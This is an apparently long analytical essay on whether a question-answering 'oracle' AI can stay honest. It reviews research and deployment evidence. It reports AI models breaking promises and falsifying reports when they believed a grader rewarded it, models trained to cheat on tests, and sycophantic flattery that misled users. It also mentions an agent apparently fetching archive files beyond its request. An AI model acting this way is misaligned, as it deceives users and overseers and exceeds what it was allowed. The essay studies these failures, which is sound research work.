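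Unlike the engineer, the researchers in these experiments already know the hidden fact, so they can tell when a probe has found it. A probe also has to learn from examples with known answers, so on harder questions it might detect what people would believe instead of what is true.

### Tests that separate honesty from accuracy

A model that sincerely repeats a common error is inaccurate but honest. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes inaccuracy from dishonesty by comparing a model's answers to two prompts about the same fact. The first is a neutral question, which establishes what the model believes. The second pressures the model to say something else, for instance by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. The answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer.

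Suppose the model tells the engineer in a neutral setting that a cell is safe up to 150 °C, when the true limit is 130 °C. The model is wrong but honest if it repeats that figure under pressure, and it is lying if it says 200 °C in the role of a supplier's sales assistant.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) ran each prompt three times and took the majority answer. It excluded items on which the model had no clear belief. Another AI model judged which version of the fact each reply asserted. In a blind check of 210 replies, a second AI judge agreed with the first 89.5% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points in lie rates may be noise.

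*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the open model Llama-3.3-70B was honest 53.6% of the time on MASK under a single pressure prompt. MASK uses situations chosen to tempt a model to lie, so this result doesn't mean that the model would lie to the engineer about half of her questions. Some of the prompts also ask for disinformation outright, and a model that writes a false advertisement for a user who asked for one isn't deceiving that user, though it may be doing harm.

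*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) takes its test from a 1982 economics model by Crawford and Sobel. In the model, an adviser knows a number that a listener has to act on, but wants the listener to choose a number higher by some bias *b*. Suppose the right amount of an additive lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the adviser wants an engineer to use 0.1 more than the right amount. If the adviser gives her an exact figure, it will be tempted to exaggerate, and she will discount the figure. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser tells her only whether the right amount is above or below 0.3.

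The experiment used eight models and 39,569 messages. Without further help, the models announced the true number plus their bias instead of playing this vague strategy, so an adviser who knew that the right amount was 0.5 announced 0.6. A listener who had learned the pattern could subtract 0.1 and recover the true number, but a new user wouldn't know to do this and would get a wrong number.

When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models could work out the ranges exactly, which the other models never did. The strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages. The vague strategy made the adviser's own result worse in 29 of 32 comparisons, because the listener had already adjusted to the adviser's habits. The stronger models could therefore be strategic but had no reason to be. The experiment does not show what they would do if being vague improved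 the adviser's result.

### Calibration and admitting ignorance

An honest oracle also has to report how sure it is. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments from 2022 in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and larger models generally did this better.

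Having a good internal estimate doesn't guarantee that the model will tell the user about it. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs three points, guessing with confidence *p* has an expected score of

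*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if *p* is above 75%, so the model does best by admitting ignorance when *p* is lower. The operator can change this threshold by changing the penalty.

Later training can damage a model's calibration. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" (OpenAI, 2023) compares the model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely afterwards. The example is old, but it shows that a model can give overconfident answers even if its estimates were once better.

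### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports, often comes from how assistants are trained. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. Human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and models trained to predict raters' preferences sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too. Training that rewards whatever raters prefer will therefore reward some sycophancy.

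Sycophancy can affect more than a user's factual beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives. A sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated its responses as better and were more willing to use it again.

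This makes user satisfaction a poor measure of alignment with the user. Bengio and colleagues use sycophancy as their everyday example of misalignment, and warn that sycophantic answers can validate dangerous beliefs or plans in psychologically vulnerable people. Released products have also had sycophancy problems. An engineer who asks "My design is safe, isn't it?" gives the model a clue about which answer will please her. She can avoid this by asking how the design is most likely to fail.

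### Does a model follow its grader?

A model may please a user simply out of a habit of agreeing. A more capable model could instead reason about how its answer will be scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

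The researchers studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), by one of the researchers, gives the example of a simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points. The boat is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that could cheat on a test but doesn't because it thinks a grader would notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

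*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports, for example, that a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of text showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Clues in the prompt make an unreliable test, though, because a model may recognise them as a test. In one case a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. Their method works as follows:

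1. Write a description of a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Have a language model turn each authority's side into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what each authority wants, not how any AI behaves.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents.
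4. Train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
5. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

Let *R*(*G*ₐ, *D*ᵦ) be how often a copy does *a* after learning that the grader *G* prefers *a* and the other authority *D* prefers *b*. The measure is

grader gap = *R*(*G*ₐ, *D*ᵦ) − *R*(*G*ᵦ, *D*ₐ)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The opposing authority is necessary because, in early trials where the documents described only one authority's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to help its user.

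The researchers first used choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Neither choice is better, so a change is easy to interpret. They took four checkpoints, versions saved at different points in one training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities drawn from four, and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

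The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and the company's leadership, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

### Honesty that depends on the reward

The most important experiment for an oracle tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't complete its task without it. One set of training documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences.

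| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, and made a promise it planned to break. A second experiment, in which the model faced trouble unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

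Training made the model's honesty depend more on its beliefs about the reward, but did not make it more dishonest across the board. When the late version believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise 91% of the time, more often than the early version did. This dependence is a serious weakness in an oracle, because users most need honesty on questions that no grader can mark.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b whose loyalties they knew, because they had trained each copy to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified the authority each copy was trained to please. It did less well with the user-pleasing model, which slightly favored the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers think this model hadn't fully learned its role.

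They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap on one matter of style was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, and 15 in the trained Kimi K2.5, up from 2. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the trained models seem to have learned something more general than a few ways to cheat on tests.

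The main weakness is that the evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model family. The tasks were short, and the researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

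Højmark and colleagues list related signs in other models, although these show awareness of graders more than loyalty to them. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore miss some of the problem.

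### Why training might spread reward-seeking

Training can make a rare habit common if the habit earns slightly more reward than the alternatives. In a simple description of selection, each round of training multiplies the odds of a habit by a fixed factor. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1% of its attempts, and each round multiplies the odds by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds, it does so in more than 99% of its attempts.

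Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general account of this process. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning as measurable quantities. The aim is to find which part of the training makes an unwanted trait spread, so that developers can change it. Van der Weij and colleagues also tested the framework on real training runs.

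It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds of reinforcement. If they all involve one kind of task, every round can reinforce a trick that works only on that task. If they are split equally among 100 kinds, only 100 rounds can reinforce each such trick, but all 10,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, found the same effect in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it started out very rare.

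This poses a problem for the feasibility claim, since an oracle that answers all sorts of questions needs varied training. An oracle trained only on battery chemistry should be less likely to learn a general strategy for pleasing graders, though nobody has tested this directly.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result can mean the documents didn't work well on a new model. Still, the result is a good reason not to generalise from o3 to every model.

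### Systems trained only to predict

The o3 result doesn't directly apply to a system trained only to predict. All four checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. A system that learns from recorded data has no grader or user whose approval it could seek.

This removes one source of dishonesty but leaves others. A model that predicts human writing will reproduce common mistakes, and may reproduce flattery, because people write both. In the loose-sensor example, a perfect predictor of the engineer's notes would predict that she writes "temperature normal", so it would be a human simulator even though no grader had rewarded it.

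Bengio and colleagues try to address this with a Predictor that distinguishes claims from facts and with consequence-invariant training. The o3 study supports their suspicion of reinforcement learning but doesn't show that their alternative works.

Researchers could adapt the same experiment to help find out. They could teach two copies of a predictor opposite beliefs about which forecasts its scoring process favours, then ask both about something unrelated to scoring, such as a cell's capacity. If their answers differed, the predictor would be responding to the score instead of the evidence.

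### Methods that improve honesty

Activation steering is one of several methods that make models more honest on tests. It shifts a model's internal activity, while the model is answering, in a direction that researchers associate with honesty. Three versions raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model had to report facts it knew or had just been given, and smaller in less familiar situations, such as those involving statistics.

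Training against examples of deception can also help. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* reports that one such method roughly halved the rate at which two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ, contradicted their beliefs under pressure. The test questions were new to the models, although 13–18% of the relevant training examples came from MASK.

Another version of the method gave QwQ an even lower lie rate, but it did so because the model often failed to answer the question. In 32% of its attempts under pressure, the model never finished its reasoning, and about 10% of its replies answered a question that it had made up. A low lie rate is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless researchers also check that the answers are still useful.

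Developers can also reward honesty directly. OpenAI trained a model with mostly ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness about uncertainty. This added training covered realistic situations in fields such as health, law and business. The model did better on over 80% of more than 50 tests outside the training data than a model that had the same total amount of training without the addition. The average improvement was over 9 percentage points.

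Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 training steps and about 51,000 sampled answers. Their model was also less affected by prompts meant to give it a harmful personality. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their artificial training data may not have been good enough to improve those models, and that newer models may have less room to improve.

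*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes a different approach to the problem of the loose sensor. During training, the model learns how reliable each of its evaluators is, from poor to good. Users then ask it to answer as though an ideal evaluator were judging it. This might bring out knowledge that ordinary graders can't check. But no ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the model might instead learn to give the answer that a slightly better-informed person would expect.

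### Are more capable models more honest?

More capable models usually know more, but they aren't reliably more honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on MASK without being more honest. OpenAI reports large improvements in honesty and related traits from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). These are successive products with different training, so the improvement may come more from the company's efforts than from greater capability.

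Reward-seeking also makes such improvements harder to interpret. A model could score higher on honesty tests because it has become more honest or because it has become better at recognising what the tests reward. The o3 study provides evidence that this difference can matter, but it examined unreleased versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the problem remains in a finished product.

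A model is most likely to answer honestly when an ordinary user sincerely asks about a well-known fact. The model can probably produce the correct answer, its training probably rewarded doing so, and nobody in the conversation is pushing for a lie. Current models can be well aligned with their users on such questions. The case for alignment is weaker when a company's instructions conflict with the user's interests, or when the user makes clear which answer she wants.

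A model's incentive to answer honestly is weakest when nobody could have graded the answer correctly during training. Even a reward-seeking model has a reason to tell the truth about a battery cell's capacity, because developers can reward it for matching laboratory measurements. But a grader who can't check whether a new battery chemistry will last eight years might reward a convincing explanation instead. A model with good reasons to doubt the cell might then still give an engineer a convincing explanation of why it will last.

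## What deployed question-answering systems have shown

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the closest thing to oracles in wide use, since they mostly only return text. People ask them their own questions, whereas in a laboratory test a researcher chooses the question and usually knows the answer.

Deployed assistants don't exactly match the design of an oracle AI. Many search the web before they answer, so they send requests to other people's computers and read pages written by people who may be trying to mislead them. Many also keep notes on a user between conversations, which removes the protection of a reset. If an assistant's notes record the engineer's enthusiasm for a design, she may not have to explain the design again, but the assistant could also use those notes to flatter her.

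A more serious difference is that companies train assistants partly on the approval of raters and users, which scores an answer by its effect on a reader. An oracle without this kind of training might behave better than today's assistants.

### How many people ask, and what for

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early November, the company's Adam Fry put ChatGPT's total at 1.2 billion, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. Google's AI Mode, which adds a chatbot to the company's search engine, also has more than a billion users, according to Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*

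Fry also estimated that people send ChatGPT about a fifth as many search-like queries as they send Google. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that this counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. The estimate therefore leaves out questions that the model answers without searching. Southern also notes that outside traffic data differ from the estimate.

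OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into three groups. "Asking" messages seek information or clarification, "doing" messages request a piece of work, and "expressing" messages share views or feelings without seeking either. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing, in a sample from personal accounts running to June 2025. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* gives the shares as 52%, 35% and 14%.

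The balance between asking and doing differs between work and other settings. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, and that asking is still the largest category outside work. These figures cover only personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that leaving out company accounts and the coding system Codex probably understates business and technical use.

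However, an oracle could handle much of what OpenAI counts as "doing" without acting in the world. If the engineer asks for a draft letter to a supplier, OpenAI counts her message as doing, but she receives only text and chooses whether to send it. The share of personal use that fits the oracle pattern is therefore probably well above half, even as companies move towards selling agents.

These numbers are nearly conclusive evidence that a question-answering system can be widely useful, but much weaker evidence that its answers serve the people who ask, since users often prefer answers that flatter them.

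### What more computation buys

A model can use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. In September 2024, OpenAI published results for its o1 model on a hard American school mathematics exam in which every answer is a whole number. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it made 64 attempts and the most common answer was taken, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

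The returns from extra attempts diminish quickly. Giving o1 64 attempts instead of one cut its error rate only from 26% to 17%, so an operator who capped it at one attempt would have lost some accuracy but saved nearly all the computation.

How much a cap on computation lowers accuracy depends on whether anyone can check the answer. The table gives the chance that the final answer is right, assuming that a model's attempts at a question are independent and that all wrong attempts give the same answer.

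| Attempts | Vote, when each attempt is right 60% of the time | Vote, when each attempt is right 40% of the time | Reliable check, when each attempt is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | Over 99.9% |

Voting among a model's answers helps when the model is usually right, but it makes a common mistake more likely to be selected. If answers can be checked reliably, one correct attempt is enough. When 1% of attempts at a problem succeed, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing a solution, and 300 have about a 95% chance. A tight limit on computation therefore reduces success most on problems that are very hard to solve and easy to check.

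A cap on computation also doesn't keep a system at one level of sophistication. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored about 95% on the following year's exam without using other software, slightly above o1's result with 1,000 attempts. The two exams had different problems, and GPT-5 may have used more computation per attempt than o1, but better training presumably accounts for much of the gain. An operator who found a safe budget for one model would need to test that budget again with the next model.

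### The proofs of 2026

Deployed systems have given their most impressive answers in mathematics, and they have reached them in several ways. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes an early result about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Physicists had calculated by hand how small numbers of gluons scatter, but the formulas became enormous as the number grew. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these formulas, found a pattern in them and proposed a formula that works for any number of gluons.

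This was very close to oracle work, because people supplied a question and received a formula. OpenAI then gave the problem to a version of GPT-5.2 inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that determines what a model is asked and how its answers are used. This system derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists had chosen the problem, and they checked the formula against known equations.

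The person asking can also supply part of the answer. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians published ten research problems whose solutions they had kept private, and OpenAI reported correct answers to six. As Anthropic points out, at least some of the prompts contained substantial guidance, and one named a technique to try. An expert may therefore get a proof from an oracle when a beginner would not.

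Much larger results followed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists results on the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and 706 significant results that OpenAI released in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*.

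Claude's role in the proof doesn't fit either label neatly. Alpöge describes weeks of joint work in which he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and then steered towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then contributed many of the decisive steps, including some in areas where Alpöge doesn't consider himself an expert. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. The exchange was more like a long consultation than a single question, but Claude also took on large tasks, such as helping to write out the whole argument in a form that a computer could check.

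Per-question caps are less effective in long consultations. If the engineer can ask a thousand questions about one problem and carry the useful parts of each answer into the next question, she supplies the memory and persistence that the oracle lacks, and the total computation can be a thousand times the cap.

The finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Mathematicians had checked it with several separate programs, so an error could go undetected only if all of them had bugs. People can therefore accept the theorem without trusting Claude's motives or understanding the argument.

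In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) notes that people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Understanding the proof may take much longer. Alpöge also produced an ordinary written version of more than 250,000 pages, but decided it was too unreadable to publish.

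### The ciphers

Historical ciphers are a useful comparison because most of the people who solved them in autumn 2026 weren't experts. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how, that September, an AI engineer named Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter from 1809. Six hours later he had the decoded text, which briefed one of Napoleon's generals on troop positions.

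Astra looked like an oracle to Church, who needed only an answer, but it worked as an agent. In those six hours, it transcribed a blurry scan, analysed the cipher, wrote programs and compared the result with historical records, according to DeepTech's Chinese-language article about the letter, *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026). Church published the cipher table and a program that reproduces the decoding so that others could check it.

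GPT-6 Astra had more freedom with a message encrypted on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account from Crypto Cellar Research, a website that collects unbroken messages. The person in charge only asked whether Astra could break any of them. Astra chose a message, guessed that it contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row, and wrote its own Enigma simulator and code-breaking program.

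A guess of this kind is called a crib. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so a code-breaker can slide the crib along the message and rule out any position where a letter lines up with the same letter in the message. For each remaining position, a program tests the machine's possible settings and discards those that lead to a contradiction. The search is long, but anyone can confirm the correct setting by using it to decode the message.

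Frode Weierud, who runs the website, was surprised by how far Astra went to gather information. It cited two files from the German federal archives that weren't on his site, and without the full logs he couldn't tell where it had found them. He thought it might have registered for a researcher's account, though he doubted that the archives would allow this. He also doubted that the files had mattered. An oracle would have had to ask its user for the files.

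An oracle could probably have solved both ciphers if its user had supplied the documents and it could write and run programs on a sealed virtual computer. But it would have needed hours, and a limit of a few minutes would probably have kept it from solving either one.

### Why some solutions are easier to trust

Church told Live Science that his answer was "mechanically testable", because a wrong key would almost certainly not produce a coherent letter that agreed with history. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, or 88 bits of uncertainty. The patterns of written English remove roughly 3.2 bits per letter, so after about 88/3.2 ≈ 28 letters, usually only the right key gives readable English. Ciphers with more complicated keys need longer messages.

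A disputed solution illustrates what happens without this protection. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave Claude Fable 5.1 web access and some encouragement, and asked it to find and solve an unsolved cipher. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Fable chose a two-line cipher from the seventeenth century and produced a solution in 44 minutes. One reader soon linked to a refutation. Others compared surviving copies of the books, and a 10 September comment on Schneier's post still treated as unresolved whether the proposed rule gives the claimed text.

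If a solver can choose the rule as well as the key, there are many more ways to get readable words from a short message, and a fluent system could find a solution that looks right but is wrong. Fable was told to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers, but that instruction couldn't guarantee that it had found a suitable one.

By mid-October, AI had cracked most of the ciphers on a well-known list kept by the patent engineer Satoshi Tomokiyo, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Tomokiyo expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) argues that models do best on problems that experts have already identified, with digitised evidence and solutions that people can clearly prove or disprove. These conditions hold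 for many questions about batteries but not for most questions about how to live.

### Where the answers went wrong

The best-known failure came from training on users' approval. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

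OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. As in the laboratory studies of sycophancy, people's approval did not reveal the problem.

Some people have suffered serious harm or distress after long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025, *The New York Times* described a Canadian man who had asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi. Over three weeks, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt it only after Gemini told him it was almost certainly false.

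The Canadian man and Alpöge both spent weeks developing new mathematics with an assistant that responded enthusiastically. Alpöge could test the result with a program that had no tendency to please him, but the Canadian man had only ChatGPT's assessment until he asked a second system.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October, the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even a rare fault in how ChatGPT responds could therefore affect many vulnerable people, though the estimate doesn't show that it harmed any of them.

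Ordinary factual errors are far more common. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in October 2025 in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Many of the problems were with sources, such as a missing citation or one that didn't support the claim, so web access alone doesn't make an answer reliable.

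Medical advice from a model can fail even when the model can identify the condition on its own. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Without a person involved, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and didn't always pick the right one of the model's suggestions.

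The news study and the medical trial both tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may make fewer errors. But better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have closed most of the gap in the medical trial. To serve its user, an oracle has to ask about missing details and make its main advice hard to misread. A test that gives the model a complete description won't measure either skill.

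Evidence about misuse is more limited. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of those tasks.

### Good conduct now and more capable systems later

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an agent that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to improve its chances. The real proof involved nothing like this, which is good evidence that even a famously hard problem doesn't require a system to seize resources. It is weaker evidence about what Bostrom feared, because his agent could act freely and was capable enough to take over, while Claude was working with a mathematician who was steering towards the same goal.

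Years of good answers might not show that a question-answering system will stay honest as it becomes more capable. They are evidence of this only to the extent that a system with bad motives would already have misbehaved visibly. Suppose someone gives nine-to-one odds that a model will be honest at any level of ability, rather than honest only while lying wouldn't benefit it. If both kinds of model would behave perfectly today, a billion good answers leave the odds at nine to one. If the second kind would have had a 50% chance of visibly misbehaving by now, a clean record raises the odds to 18 to one.

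The gap between the systems people have observed and the ones they worry about can also close quickly, so a safety record from 2025 may be weak evidence about the safety of a model released in 2027. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, a forecasting site still expected a proof of the hypothesis around 2035.

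Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet a weapon, though the same process might soon produce one. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Williams considers the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

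Either outcome would cause difficulties for an oracle's users. If ability grows mainly where programs can check the answers, a model could earn a strong reputation from its proofs and code while its advice on questions that can't be checked improved much less. The engineer would then have good reason to trust its calculation of her cell's capacity, and she might also trust its opinion on whether to risk her company on the design.

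## Competition from agents and the need for self-improvement

Even if an oracle told the engineer the truth about every cell, she might choose a system that also orders the materials and runs the tests. Gwern argued in 2016 that agents would win such competitions for two reasons. People will pay more for a system that acts without waiting for them, and a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computation will become more intelligent than one that can't. If so, there might be little demand for an oracle even if it is safe and useful.

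### The price of waiting for a person

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that gives the speedup of a whole process when one part of it gets faster. If a person's reading and approval take up a share *h* of a task's time, removing that step makes the task 1/(1 − *h*) times as fast. Three invented tasks show how much the gain varies.

| Task | Time without the person | Time for a person to read and approve | Speed-up from removing the person |
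|---|---|---|---|
| Building and testing a battery cell | 60 days | 1 day | 1.02 times |
| Running one test of a program | 10 seconds | 90 seconds | 10 times |
| Running the same test on a faster computer | 1 second | 90 seconds | 91 times |

The engineer loses almost no time by reviewing each design, because the laboratory work is slow. When a programmer has to approve every test, the approvals take up most of the time, and their share grows as computers get faster. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If people cause half the delay in a firm's trades, improving its software can at most double its trading speed.

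People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click. But the argument for removing people is unusually strong in chess, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. When the engineer reviews a design, she also checks whether it is what she wanted, and she would still need to do that with a stronger system.

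Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### Choosing what to learn

The second argument is about intelligence. Suppose the engineer knows that an electrolyte breaks down somewhere within a one-volt range, and she wants to find the limit to the nearest thousandth of a volt. If she tests voltages at random, she will need roughly a thousand tests. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she will need only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a similar general result for simple learning problems, where choosing the examples can cut the number needed to reach an error rate ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

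A system that can't choose its actions may never encounter a success to learn from. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a recording of a million random movements might contain no successful grips. A system that controls the arm can make progress by trying its best guess, observing the result and adjusting. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, learned to predict human players' moves and then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

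Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can always match the tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also covers only ability, so the more capable agent could still be far more dangerous.

Most of Gwern's examples don't require a system to affect the outside world. A network can choose which part of a question to concentrate on, how long to compute and which recorded examples to study. AlphaGo played its games against itself inside a computer. An oracle could do all of this and still affect the world only through its answers. Real experiments do require action in the world, but the oracle could name the next voltage and the engineer could run the test. Ten rounds of this would take her some time, so the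 oracle's disadvantage here is again the delay of waiting for people, rather than lower intelligence.

### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

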